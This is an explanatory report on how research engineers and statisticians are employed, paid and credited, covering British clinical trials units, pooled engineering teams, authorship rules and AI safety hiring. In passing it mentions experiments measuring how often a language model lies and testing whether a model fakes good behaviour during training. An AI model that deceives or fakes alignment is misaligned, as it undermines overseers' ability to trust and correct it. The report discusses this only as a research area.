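A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and a randomised trial assigns their treatments by chance. The chief investigator, often a doctor, leads the trial and knows the disease, but may never have coordinated twenty hospitals or analysed the data they send back. A clinical trials unit employs specialists in this work.

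### What a trials unit does

The UKCRC Registered CTU Network's *The CTU Offer* describes the work of British units, which runs roughly in this order:

1. The unit helps the chief investigator settle the question, choose a design, work out the cost and write the grant application. The network asks investigators to make contact at least three months before the deadline.
2. Once the trial has funding, the unit helps write the protocol, which is the detailed plan, and designs the forms on which hospitals record their data. It also obtains approval from an ethics committee and, for trials of medicines, from the regulator.
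3. The unit brings in hospitals and assigns each patient to a treatment. Investigators and research staff at the hospitals recruit the patients.
4. During the trial, staff check the incoming data and report to the committees that oversee it.
5. The unit's statisticians carry out the interim and final analyses.

For *Comparative costs and activity from a sample of UK clinical trials units* (2017), Hind, Reeves and colleagues asked five units to price the same imaginary trial, lasting five and a half years at 20 centres. The four units that used their own statisticians wanted two to three full-time equivalent staff. A typical team had a full-time trial manager, about 30% of a junior statistician's time and 5% of a senior one's, and about 30% of the time of a data manager, who looks after data quality. Programmers often worked on the database for only three to six months in the first year.

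At 30%, the junior statistician would give the trial about 1.65 person-years in all, at a fairly steady rate. The actual work comes in bursts, when the statistician drafts the analysis plan or runs the final analysis, so units average the cost and move people between trials. But one unit's representative warned that junior statisticians burn out if they handle four to six studies at once.

The median price was £769,637, with a range from £661,112 to £1,383,323. The most expensive unit had average staff costs, but its university's overheads made up 59% of the total.

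### Registration and the work before a grant

Britain has 50 registered units, according to the network's *About Us* page. A committee of British and international trial specialists has reviewed applications since 2007. The network's 2023 guidance, *UKCRC Registration of Clinical Trials Units*, requires a fully registered unit to have at least two senior statisticians, two senior trial managers, experienced IT support and a named person responsible for quality. The network would prefer these core posts to have funding that does not depend on particular projects. The unit must also be able to keep its trials going if somebody leaves, whereas at Princeton a project may stop when its engineer leaves.

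Units receive no money for registering and pay £3,000 a year plus tax to stay registered. Registration is still valuable because key funders award money only to registered units, as McFadden, Bashir and colleagues (2015) report in *The impact of registration of clinical trials units*. The network recently reviewed its criteria for the next round, in spring 2027, and according to its *Registration Criteria* page, nobody recommended major structural changes.

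Units also need funding for the help they give before a grant exists. In its *Core Activities Survey 2015*, the network asked the 45 units then registered which of their activities a trial's grant should not have to cover. All 34 that replied included refining the trial's design, and 91% included preparing the grant proposal. Most thought that grants could fairly pay for data management and follow-up. Unit directors have an interest in more core funding, but they are right that a rejected application produces no grant to charge.

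Some of this money comes from charities and the government. Cancer Research UK's page *Our Clinical Trials Units* lists seven units that it funds. The NIHR, England's main public funder of health research, used to give units money to help improve grant applications. That scheme ended in September 2023, and a new Research Support Service replaced it. One of the service's eight hubs, which includes four trials units, received £16.5 million over five years, according to the University of Southampton's *NIHR announces new Research Support Service funding* (2023).

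Core funding can also make individual trials cheaper. One unit in the pricing exercise cut its trial manager's hours from full-time to 40% once all the hospitals had opened, and to 20% when only follow-up remained. It could take this risk because other staff were available if something went wrong.

Trials units do unpaid work even after they win a grant, because some funders release the money only once the trial has all its approvals. The network's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* reports that a 2025 survey recorded the amount of this work for the first time.

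### How American statisticians charge for their time

Many American universities have a biostatistics core, a pooled team of statisticians for medical researchers. *Ten Essential Practices for Developing or Reforming a Biostatistics Core*, a guide for cancer centres, recommends that investigators get free help with protocols and grant applications, paid for by the centre's federal support grant. In return, investigators would budget for at least 10% of a statistician's time in every major research grant application. For other work, a researcher can pay by the hour or fund part of a statistician's salary. Many centres avoid hourly fees because such fees discourage people from asking for help.

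A statistician funded at 10% per grant needs ten grants to fill a full-time job. *Raising the Profile of Collaborative Biostatisticians in Team Science* argues that statisticians whose whole salary has to come from grants have no time to advise trainees. By contrast, *Exploring the potential of large language models* describes a free advice service at Freiburg's medical statistics institute, where more than 20 scientists handle over 250 requests a year alongside their own research. That is about a dozen requests each, which is manageable for advice but would not be for running whole studies.

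Paying for a statistician does not buy the right to leave them off the paper, at least under UC Davis Health's *Manuscript Information* guidelines.

### Help before the data exist

The statistician Ronald Fisher compared being consulted after an experiment to conducting a post-mortem, in which the statistician "can perhaps say what the experiment died of". *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* repeats the remark because many medical projects still involve a statistician too late or not at all.

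A simple calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose 30% of patients die on the old treatment and 20% on the new one. The number of patients needed in each group, n, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

An investigator who recruits 100 patients per group has only about a 38% chance of detecting the difference. A statistician consulted afterwards can explain this but cannot add the missing patients, randomise patients who have already been treated, or recover a measurement that nobody took.

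Researchers often ask statisticians for help late in a project. *Incorporating professional recommendations into a graduate-level statistical consulting laboratory* covers 160 requests accepted by a student-staffed service at Virginia Commonwealth University between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 87% asked for help with analysis and 33% for help with design (some asked for both). These figures understate early requests, because the service passed most grant applications on to faculty statisticians. *Advancing translational science through biostatistics, epidemiology, and research design consultations* evaluates a programme in Georgia. Of the researchers who replied, 48% had sought help in the early stages of a grant application. 69% were extremely satisfied with the help and 19% were somewhat satisfied, but this does not show that they won more grants or published better papers.

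Douglas Altman, Steven Goodman and Sara Schroter came closer to measuring results in a 2002 JAMA article. They asked researchers who had submitted papers to the BMJ and Annals of Internal Medicine whether a statistician or other methods specialist had helped, and compared the answers with the journals' decisions. Editors were more likely to reject a paper without sending it for outside review if no specialist had helped. However, a well-funded group is more likely both to have a statistician and to run a study that editors want, so the specialist's help may not explain the difference. The case for early help therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of study design, which is convincing enough for trials.

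### Refusing the person who pays

Min Qi Wang, Alice Yan and Ralph Katz surveyed American biostatisticians about improper requests from the researchers they advised. Their paper, *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting* (2018), is based on 390 usable replies. The questionnaire listed 18 kinds of request and asked how often each had occurred in the past five years and how serious it was. Berezow (2018), in *1 in 4 Statisticians Say They Were Asked to Commit Scientific Fraud*, gives some of the results:

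| Request | Statisticians who had received it |
|---|---|
| Falsify statistical significance | 3% |
| Change data to get the desired outcome | 7% |
| Remove or alter records to support the hypothesis | 24% |
| Underreport results that were not significant | 55% |

Requests to remove or alter records are not necessarily fraud, though Berezow calls them that. *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants* (Shuster and Delcher, 2019) points out that the question required statisticians to guess the researcher's motive. A researcher who wants to drop a patient's record may have a good reason, such as a faulty measurement, or may not understand the statistics.

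The response rate is also uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, the team contacted 522 statisticians, which would mean that 75% gave usable replies. Shuster and Delcher, who had the survey data, put the number contacted at 800, which would make the rate 49%. People with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer, so Shuster and Delcher assumed that nobody who failed to reply had received any of the three worst requests. They still estimated that more than 1,800 members of the American Statistical Association had received at least one of these requests over five years. But they applied the survey's rate to all 17,400 members, many of whom may not advise medical researchers.

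The most common requests were less dramatic. In a pilot survey of 112 statisticians, Wang, Yan and Katz (2017) found that 60% had been asked to report results before the data had been cleaned and checked. A research engineer might get the same request just before a conference deadline.

None of this shows that payment makes the requests hard to refuse. The 2018 survey did not record how the statisticians responded to the requests, or compare those paid by the investigator with those paid by someone else. Younger statisticians reported the requests most often, perhaps because researchers thought they would be easier to pressure, or because they handle more of the data. Rank can also matter. *Standards of Conducts for Biostatisticians and Stem Cell Researchers* notes that statisticians in low-ranking company jobs may find it hard to speak frankly to their supervisors.

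Still, staff have a clear financial incentive to avoid falling out with the investigators who fund them. A statistician with ten grants at 10% each risks a tenth of their salary by falling out with one investigator, while an engineer paid entirely by one PI risks all of it. Being employed by an outside organisation does not remove the problem if the lab can end the arrangement after two months, as it could under BERI's trials. Princeton's co-funded engineers are safer because their jobs do not depend on any one partner.

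### What an independent unit can protect

Besides a secure salary, statisticians in a trials unit have some protection from pressure to produce favourable results. They write the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for anyone to choose a more flattering analysis later. Outside committees, which often include staff from other units, monitor the trial. Key funders also require a trials unit, so an investigator who dislikes a statistician's answer cannot easily do without one.

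Units are not fully independent of investigators, though. They need a steady supply of grants, and every unit in the 2014 survey regarded maintaining long-term collaborations as core work. A unit with a reputation for being difficult might lose future trials, which is a good reason to have outside committees as well.

The evidence that registration improves trials is limited. McFadden and colleagues found more written procedures and better database systems over three rounds of review between 2007 and 2012. However, some of them were on the review panel and were judging a process they had helped to run, and better procedures do not guarantee more accurate results. A stronger study would compare errors in similar trials run with and without a registered unit, but this is difficult when funders avoid trials without one.

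It is also unclear whether units make trials faster. They ask for months of notice and add their own checks. But one respondent to the network's survey said that investigators who prepare the early regulatory paperwork themselves often cause problems that later require several amendments.

### Fixed protocols and weekly changes

Five units could price the same trial because its protocol fixed the design, the number of hospitals and a 66-month timetable. Trials often run late, but their research question and main measure of success are supposed to stay the same. Machine learning researchers may change both within a week. The ETH Zürich group, for example, corrected a mistake in how it graded short replies. Under a strict protocol, the group might have had to keep the mistake or wait for permission to fix it.

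Mistakes are also easier to undo in most AI experiments. A group with enough compute can train a model again, while a badly designed trial wastes years and exposes patients to risk for nothing. This weakens the argument for involving an engineer before the first run. It would also be hard to justify two or three full-time staff and several oversight committees for a three-month experiment.

The medical approach fits better at the end of a project, when a group has found something and wants to confirm it. Before the final run, the researchers could write down which models, tests and number of random seeds they will use, and when they will exclude an answer. An engineer whose job does not depend on the PI could then run the experiment or check the code. The group could still change its mind every week until then, and the check might take days instead of years.

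## Who sets the direction, who does the work and who gets credit

Whether an engineer can tell a PI that an experiment is badly designed depends partly on who pays the engineer and who gives the instructions. The arrangements described so far divide these powers in many ways.

| Arrangement | Who employs the engineers | Who chooses the projects | Who directs the daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | The university | The PI | The PI |
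| BERI | BERI | The lab, with approval from BERI or a funder | The lab |
| FAR in 2022 | FAR | FAR, from researchers' ideas | FAR's managers and the research lead |
| Open Athena | Open Athena | Open Athena, and partly ARIA in Britain | The engineers and the partner lab |
| Laude's Slingshots | Laude | Laude, from applications | Unclear, though Terminal-Bench had a leader from each side |
| NDIF and Inspect | The institutions that build the tools | The tool's own team | The tool's own team |
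| Princeton | The university | A faculty committee picks the partners, who pick projects with the group | The partner, for about 85% of the engineer's time |
| Manchester | The university | PIs with grants to pay for the work | The pool's managers assign staff to each PI's project |
| Kempner Institute | Harvard | The institute | The engineering team |
| Netherlands eScience Center | The Center | A panel and the Center's board | The engineers, in a joint team with the researchers |
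| XSEDE | Mostly the experts' own universities and supercomputer centres | XSEDE's reviewers | The expert and the PI, under a work plan |
| ARCHER2's software calls | Whichever university the applicant chooses | An expert panel | The applicant's team |
| British trials units | Mostly universities | Research funders | The unit and the chief investigator, under a protocol |

Employers seldom control the daily work alone, except in teams that build tools or serve a single institute. FAR came close to having sole control even before it turned to its own research.

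Two labs in the same row can still work very differently. One PI may send the engineer a list of tasks, while another plans the whole experiment with the engineer.

### Three divisions of labour

A scientist can write a specification and leave the engineer to carry it out. This suits jobs like CHAI's website, where anyone can see whether the result is right. But an experiment can fail even if the engineer makes no mistakes. Suppose a PI wants to know how often a language model lies. The PI specifies 500 factual questions, a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer wrongly, and a grader that counts false answers. The engineer builds this correctly, and the model gives 150 false answers. The lab reports that the model lies 30% of the time, although the grader doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

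However, a model that doesn't know the answer isn't lying. If it gets 100 of those 150 questions wrong even without the prompt, at most 50 of its answers were lies, or 10% of the total. The run without the prompt might have taken an afternoon, but the specification didn't include it, and no test of the code would show that it was missing.

In *Making Software Work Sustainable for the Academic Research Group*, Sutherland, Neang and Lee (2025) describe a specification that failed in an oceanography lab. A research professor they call Franz needed software to analyse data from a new instrument. He consulted a group of computer scientists at his university, who designed a database system that he found overcomplicated and unusable. Franz described this way of working as one meeting to explain what he wanted and another, two months later, to see the final product.

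He then spent a week reworking the software side by side with a student from that group. This went much better, and Franz learned enough to maintain the code later. When a scientist and an engineer design the work together, each can correct the other before they have built much. In the example about lying, an engineer who had helped plan the test might have asked what a wrong answer would prove.

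The remaining mistakes tend to arise because neither person knows what the other is assuming. Suppose a student and an engineer are training a classifier to recognise deceptive conversations. The student writes 200 conversations, each in five different wordings, and assumes the engineer will keep all five versions of a conversation in the same set. The engineer assumes the 1,000 records are unrelated and assigns them to training and testing at random. Nearly every conversation in the test set then has a close copy in the training data, so the classifier can score well just by memorising topics.

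Joint design also takes a lot of the scientist's time. An engineer who owns a shared tool needs less of that time, but has to choose settings for experiments they will never see. For instance, Inspect's default grader for factual answers is documented to have each model grade itself. If a student uses it to compare two models, the comparison is unfair, because the model that grades more leniently may appear to answer more accurately.

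Designing a new safety experiment jointly is usually worth the extra time, because the worst mistakes are often about what the test measures. A specification is enough for converting datasets to a common format. Building a tool makes sense once several labs need the same thing and roughly agree on how it should work.

### Specialists or better-trained scientists

Franz's lab eventually found a lasting solution in Columbo (also a pseudonym), a laboratory technician who had started writing scripts in his spare time and gradually became a software specialist. Columbo was a permanent member of the lab, so he could take on the harder parts of Franz's software and keep working on it. Sutherland and colleagues call this approach "differentiating expertise", because some members specialise in software and others in the science.

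Having specialists run analyses can leave scientists dependent on them. One doctoral student called a colleague a "crutch" because he could quickly run analyses that would take her hours or days to reconstruct. She worried about what would happen when she moved to a job without him.

Sutherland and colleagues compared the oceanographers with a group of about six radio cosmologists, who spread the skill among themselves instead. In this approach, called "practice integration", the researchers wrote tests and tutorials and reviewed one another's code. They applied these standards mainly to shared software and anything essential to a paper, but not to quick exploratory plots. The cosmologists did not have to explain their science to an outsider, but somebody had to insist on the standards, and a professor said that people took turns "being the bad guy".

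The study compares only two groups, so it can't show which approach leads to better science. Still, AI safety students are more like the cosmologists, who had long programmed as part of their job, than like oceanographers who also had to learn to run instruments at sea. An engineer in a safety lab might therefore do more good by reviewing the students' most important code than by taking it over. Training a large model across many chips is different, because few students have done it before.

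Leading AI companies have partly merged the jobs of scientist and engineer, as Jones reported of Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* now tells applicants that all of its papers have engineers among their authors. OpenAI used a single advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, to recruit scientists and engineers who "move fluidly between research and implementation" to automate its research.

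These are recruiting pages, so they probably make the work sound freer than it is. But a company can merge the jobs more easily than a university, because it employs and promotes everyone involved. A university also has to leave each doctoral student enough original work for a thesis.

### Why laboratory helpers went unnamed

Scientists have long published without naming the people who helped them. Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, studied the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist and physicist. Boyle paid assistants to operate his equipment and make many of the observations, but he seldom named them in print. Shapin argued that readers trusted an experiment because a gentleman vouched for it, and that they did not think a paid servant could speak independently. They also regarded the assistants' work as mere skill and the master's thinking as the source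 of knowledge.

A research engineer has far more independence than Boyle's servants, but a PI can still treat the hypothesis as research and the code as help. In machine learning this distinction often doesn't hold, because writing the code involves choosing which answers to exclude or how to grade them, and those choices can change the result.

*Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) measured how often people who write code for a paper are not named as authors. For 19,900 papers, the study matched each paper's authors with the accounts that had contributed to its code. In 28.6% of the papers, at least one contributor did not match any author. This figure overstates the problem, because some authors use accounts that are hard to recognise. When Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched people by hand, they concluded that 39% were not authors and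 30.5% probably were, and they could not classify the rest.

Many contributors left off the author list had done fairly little. Among the confirmed non-authors, even the most active quarter made around 11% of the recorded changes to a project's code. Some may have fixed a bug or two and never expected authorship.

The study's findings on careers are harder to interpret. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Authors who contributed code to every paper in the dataset had an h-index 62% lower than those who never did, after adjustment for how many papers they had published. But professors often leave the coding to students, who have had less time to collect citations. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was only 22%, and those who coded occasionally had a higher h-index than those who never did.

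About 70% of first authors contributed code, compared with 10% of middle authors and 8% of last authors. An engineer who takes over the coding may therefore also take over much of the work that normally makes a student the first author. A lab can avoid some resentment by discussing this before the engineer starts.

### Rules for authorship

Medical journals have detailed rules on who is an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, written by an international committee of medical journal editors, requires each author to do all of the following:

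1. Contribute substantially to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about its accuracy.

An engineer who builds and runs an experiment has a good claim to have acquired its data. ICMJE doesn't allow a PI to keep the engineer off the paper by never sharing the draft. Anyone who has made a substantial contribution should get the chance to review the draft and approve the final version. Accountability is a bigger obstacle to authorship for an engineer who spends three months on a project and doesn't want to answer for its conclusions years later.

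CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles, lets a paper record who did what. Its "Software" role covers writing programs and testing existing code. The work at ETH Zürich would also have counted as "Data curation", "Validation" and "Investigation", which includes performing experiments, so listing an engineer only under "Software" would understate their contribution. However, NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* says the list is not designed to determine authorship. A lab can use it to describe the work of people who are not authors, but still has to decide who should be an author.

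The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large astronomy project, went much further. Under the policy in SDSS (2003), anyone who had done the equivalent of two years' full-time work on its equipment or software could become a "builder". Builders had the right to co-author every scientific paper based on the survey's unreleased data, even after they left. The people who did the analysis were listed first and the others followed alphabetically, so builders got credit and readers could still see who had led the study.

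A builder could apparently become an author without reading the paper, which would conflict with the medical journals' rules. Under SDSS's current *Publication Policy*, builders, now called "Architects", can join only scientific papers that they have read and broadly understand. The survey has also relaxed its work requirement to one year, which can be part-time or unpaid.

The makers of Inspect or NNsight could not easily demand the same right, because anyone can download open-source software, whereas astronomers had to accept the survey's rules before they could see its unreleased data. Developers can more easily copy the survey's other requirement, that scientific papers cite the relevant technical papers, if they publish a paper about their tool, as the developers of *imitation* did.

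Princeton's rule is simpler. Cosden says the group typically recommends making an engineer a co-author if the publication would not have been possible without them. This works well when an engineer builds something nobody else in the lab could, but is less helpful when a student could have done the same work with another six months. Taken literally, the rule could also make the person who keeps the cluster running a co-author.

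### Co-author or service provider

The best argument for making engineers full co-authors is that authorship gives them some power over the paper. Under the medical journals' rules, every author has to approve the final version, so an engineer who knows the grading is wrong can refuse. Someone named only in the acknowledgements has no such veto. Authorship would make an objection harder to ignore, though it would not remove the pressure that statisticians report.

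Authorship also makes the job more attractive to people who might want to return to research, and some universities already treat creating software as grounds for authorship. The University of Rochester lists it among the substantial contributions that can qualify someone, although that person must also meet other criteria. *Authorship and Licensing Guidelines*, from the university team CCT Data Science, says that team members should be authors when they are substantially involved, even if they don't write any of the text.

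There are also good reasons to keep engineering as a service with clear limits. An engineer who needs papers may prefer a new experiment to six months of fixing old software. A co-author also benefits from an exciting result, so is not ideal for checking it independently. And a service role lets an engineer who wants to finish an agreed task do so without joining months of rewriting and peer review.

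Acknowledgements can help a computing group secure core funding, which is why the University of Bath's *Acknowledging Research Computing in publications* asks researchers to acknowledge its group. But acknowledgements help the group more than they help the engineer, who may need a record of their own work to get the next job.

Neither approach suits every project. Dutton Lab (2026), a policy for sharing a university lab's equipment and expertise, combines them. Some users only have to acknowledge the lab and whoever paid for the equipment. If a project depends on the lab members' expertise, for example to develop new code or interpret complex data, those members should have the opportunity to become authors.

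A research engineer who helps design an experiment, or writes substantial new code for it, should be offered authorship and should have to read the paper before accepting. The developer of a general tool should normally get a citation. An engineer who independently checks the final run should get a named acknowledgement that describes the check.

### What to agree before work starts

Credit is much harder to settle after the work is done. In *On credit attribution and research software*, Sciarra (2026) describes a dispute in theoretical physics that began when former collaborators reused software he had helped develop. He had made 91% of the recorded changes to one of the programs. At the end of 2023 he asked to discuss his role in the new study, which he says was also based on his idea. The group agreed to add him as an author of a conference paper, but he says the others withdrew before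 signing the agreement. Germany's national research ombuds committee later supported publication without him as a co-author, as long as the paper recognised his contributions. It closed the case in April 2026.

This is one side's account, and the disagreement was about ideas as well as code. But the disagreement took more than two years to resolve, longer than many engineers stay with a lab. Sciarra also points out that employers often own the software their staff write, but the legal right to reuse it does not settle who deserves credit.

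Princeton gives prospective partners a written guide that covers publications and authorship, how to choose projects, what engineers and partners should expect, performance reviews, and where the engineer will sit (Cosden, 2023, *Research Software Engineering Group*). Cosden reports that the guide greatly reduced the number of questions from partners.

South Dakota State University's *Authorship Guidelines* recommends a written agreement on the order of authors, acknowledgements, ownership of data and materials, and conditions for publishing. An engineer's agreement with a lab should cover these points and several others:

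- What the engineer will deliver first, how much of their week the lab gets, and when the job counts as finished.
- Who sets priorities each week, and who decides if the PI and the engineer's manager disagree.
- Who checks that the experiment measures the right thing, and how the engineer can object before the lab runs it or publishes the result.
- What would make the engineer an author, where their name would go relative to the student's, and whether the same terms apply to later papers that reuse the code.
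- Who owns the code, when the lab will release it, and whether the engineer can use it elsewhere. A lab that studies attacks on AI models should also say what it will keep private.
- Who will maintain the code after the engineer leaves, for how long, and with what money.
- Who will settle a dispute. ICMJE refers authorship disputes to the institutions where the work took place, but an engineer on loan may have an employer outside the university, so the two organisations should choose one person or committee in advance.

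The lab and the engineer should revisit the terms when the project changes. Harvard FAS's *Guidelines on Authorship and Acknowledgement* recommends discussing credit early, often, and whenever someone joins or leaves. For a safety lab, a change of experiment is another good time to discuss it, because an engineer hired to run a fixed test may now be helping to design a new one.

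## What an engineer costs, and how to tell whether the money is well spent

An engineer costs the same in a slow month as in a busy one, so the share of the week a lab gets affects the price of the help as well as the terms of the agreement. Utilisation is the share of an engineer's paid hours that goes to the projects of the researchers supported. The rest goes to training, meetings and gaps between projects, and somebody has to pay for it:

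cost per project hour = yearly cost ÷ (paid hours per year × utilisation)

### From a salary to an hourly price

Suppose an AI safety non-profit pays a research engineer $170,000 a year. Benefits such as health insurance add 25%, which brings the cost to $212,500. Management and administration add 20% to that, for a total of $255,000. With 1,620 hours in a working year, the figure the Netherlands eScience Center has used, an hour of project work costs:

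- $255,000 ÷ (1,620 × 0.75) ≈ $210 at 75% utilisation
- $255,000 ÷ (1,620 × 0.50) ≈ $315 at 50% utilisation

Raising utilisation from 50% to 75% saves as much per hour as cutting the salary, and everything that scales with it, by a third.

The salary is in line with recent advertisements. It is the midpoint of the range the Center for AI Safety offered for a research engineer in San Francisco, in a posting that has since closed. FAR.AI advertised the same kind of job on a job board in June 2026, with a lower midpoint of $145,000. Its advertisement *Senior Research Engineer* offered $150,000 to $250,000 for a more experienced person who would also mentor colleagues and help them when they got stuck. At the $200,000 midpoint of that range, the yearly cost rises to $300,000 and the hourly price at 75% utilisation to about $245.

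The 25% for benefits is slightly low for a university. *The costs and benefits of a modified biomedical science workforce* (Schaller, 2021) used a survey that put benefits at about 30% of salary at American doctoral universities, which would add $8 an hour. The 20% for management is more doubtful. It corresponds to one manager for every five engineers, with similar pay. Princeton's directors oversee nine engineers each, but a new organisation with two engineers and a full-time manager would have to add 50%, raising its price to about $260 an hour. None of these figures includes computing or a university's general overheads.

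The $125,000 a year used earlier for a BERI engineer looks low, because on these assumptions it covers a salary of only $83,000. The $12 million that FAR.AI received for grants to researchers would pay for 47 person-years at $255,000 each, instead of 96 at $125,000. Engineers in the Netherlands cost much less per hour, but a funder in Berkeley cannot hire at Dutch salaries.

### What eight labs gain by sharing

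A single lab has trouble keeping utilisation high because it needs an engineer only some of the time. Suppose eight labs each need one in 30% of months, and that one lab's needs have nothing to do with another's. The chance that exactly k labs need an engineer in a given month is:

P(k) = C(8, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁸⁻ᵏ

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k labs from eight. On average 2.4 labs need help at once, and more than four do so in only 6% of months. A shared team can therefore be much smaller than eight:

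| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Months in which every lab that needs an engineer has one | Utilisation | Cost per project hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate engineers | $2,040,000 | 100% | 30% | $525 |
| Pool of four | $1,020,000 | 94% | 58% | $270 |
| Pool of three | $765,000 | 81% | 71% | $220 |

The fourth engineer in the pool has work in only 19% of months, so each hour they spend on projects costs about $810. That may still be worth paying if waiting would make a lab miss a conference and publish six months later. If waiting only means a slower month, three engineers are enough.

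The table overstates the advantage of pooling in two ways. A PI would have the lab's own engineer tidy old code or teach students during the 70% of the year without project work. If these tasks are worth half as much as a project, the price of the lab's own engineer falls from $525 to about $240. Engineers in a pool of three can use their spare time in the same way, which lowers their price to about $185, so pooling is still cheaper, but by much less. Pooled engineers also have to learn each new experiment. If an assignment lasts three months and they spend the first three weeks learning, the $220 in the table rises to about $290.

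The assumption that labs' needs are unrelated is harder to defend, because machine learning groups submit papers to the same few conferences and so tend to need help in the same weeks. Suppose each lab still needs an engineer in 30% of months on average, but with a 60% chance in each of the four months before major deadlines and a 15% chance in each of the other eight. A pool of three engineers is then busy 59% of the time instead of 71%, and its price rises to about $270 an hour. In 98% of the quiet months, the pool can serve every lab that needs help, but it can do so in only 17% of the deadline months. A pool of four can do so in 41% of the deadline months. Even a pool of six would fall short in about one deadline month in nine, and its engineers would be busy only 39% of the time over the year.

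If all eight labs needed an engineer in the same months, engineers in a pool of any size would be busy 30% of the time, no better than eight separate hires. A pool of fewer than eight would cost less only because some labs would go without an engineer.

The manager of a pool can reduce this problem by choosing labs with different schedules, such as machine learning groups and social scientists who publish in journals, or by saving maintenance of shared tools for the quiet months. Asking labs to run their experiments earlier would help most, but students under deadline pressure may not be able to.

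### Are engineers what labs are short of?

An engineer with a low hourly rate isn't good value if the lab is short of something other than engineering. In 2021 Andy Jones wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a lack of engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work, but recent surveys of AI safety employers mostly point to a shortage of senior people.

The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations turn down promising people even when they have money to hire them. MATS trains junior researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for employers to absorb them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations had published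 on hiring over about three years, reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 alone, but finds that research managers are particularly scarce. It also warns that many of the available sources were old or unreliable.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of people running leading AI safety organisations. They listed chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI as the hardest people to find, but did not list engineers.

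Another version of the objection is that the field lacks ideas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals for about $40 million in grants, including for work on methods that would still be safe when AI is far more capable than people. The funder doubted that the remaining barriers to such methods were "a straightforward engineering challenge" and wanted fundamental research instead. If the funder is right, a faster training program will not help much with the hardest part of the problem.

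But the same call covered 21 research areas, and many of them involve experiments on current models, such as testing whether a model fakes good behaviour during training. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay salaries for these projects. A researcher with a new theory will usually want to test it on a real model too, which means someone has to build the test.

The hiring surveys also mostly covered companies, non-profits and government bodies, which can hire engineers at competitive salaries and may lack people to lead the research. A university group, by contrast, already has a PI with ideas and several students, but often nobody who has trained a large model before. The surveys also measure which jobs are hard to fill, not how much research one more person would add. An organisation could find it easy to hire engineers and still benefit greatly from another one.

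Not all employers treat engineers as plentiful. In MATS's 2024 interviews, technical safety organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted "iterators" (researchers who can run experiments quickly on an established line of work), followed by machine learning engineers. In the 2025 interviews, iterators were still in strong demand, although most technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* lists engineers among the people employers wanted, but only those who could turn vague requirements into a working system by themselves.

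The objection is therefore strongest against lending out junior engineers, because in a small lab the PI or the best student would have to supervise them. A senior engineer can free some of the PI's time by supervising students' technical work, and that time is worth far more than the $35-an-hour difference between the two salaries above.

Labs also differ in what they are short of, and a funder can look for the shortage directly. A group is short of engineers if it has designed three experiments and has nobody to run them, though the funder should also check whether it lacks compute. If a group's engineer keeps waiting for the PI to decide what to do next, the group is short of senior time.

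### What studies of laboratory staff found

Economists have studied staffing more closely in biology labs than in AI labs. In *Bringing the lab back in*, Conti and Liu (2015) used complete staff lists from MIT's biology department for 1966 to 2000 to compare each lab's staff with its publications. Their data contained 1,482 yearly records of labs run by 119 PIs. An average lab had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians.

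*Who to Hire?*, Howie's article in a laboratory supplier's magazine about a study by Conti and Liu, reports that an extra postdoc was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year and an extra graduate student with 0.14. An extra technician made no measurable difference. But when Conti and Liu counted only papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, technicians made about as much difference as graduate students, and postdocs without their own fellowships made no measurable difference.

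This pattern would make sense if technicians make difficult experiments possible instead of speeding up routine ones. A research engineer might do the same for a safety lab, in which case counting papers would miss most of the benefit. But the causation may run the other way, because a lab close to a major discovery can more easily raise money for technicians. The number of technicians also stayed roughly constant over the 35 years, which could have made any effect on ordinary papers hard to detect. And a biology technician's job in 1980 was very different from training language models.

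Schaller's figures are for a closer equivalent, the staff scientist, who has a doctorate and a permanent research job. Dividing the yearly costs by the numbers of papers gives:

| Position | Yearly cost | Papers per year | Cost per paper | First-author papers per year | Cost per first-author paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $33,639 | 1.37 | $24,600 | 0.88 | $38,200 |
| Postdoc | $64,194 | 1.57 | $40,900 | 0.89 | $72,100 |
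| Staff scientist | $102,034 | 3.02 | $33,800 | 0.89 | $114,600 |

A staff scientist costs less per paper than a postdoc, but three times as much per first-author paper as a student. Including tuition, which averages about $18,400, raises the student's cost per paper to $38,000 and makes the staff scientist cheaper per paper than the student too. A PI who doesn't pay the tuition has good reason to hire another student, even when a staff scientist would be better value for the university.

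The figure of 3.02 papers for a staff scientist is partly a guess. The American programme that funds staff scientists was too new to provide enough data, so Schaller instead used data on people who held an award for postdocs about to start their own labs. The students and postdocs in the comparison had also won competitive awards. Postdocs who won one type of fellowship published 17% more than unsuccessful applicants, so the table may overstate what an ordinary hire would produce.

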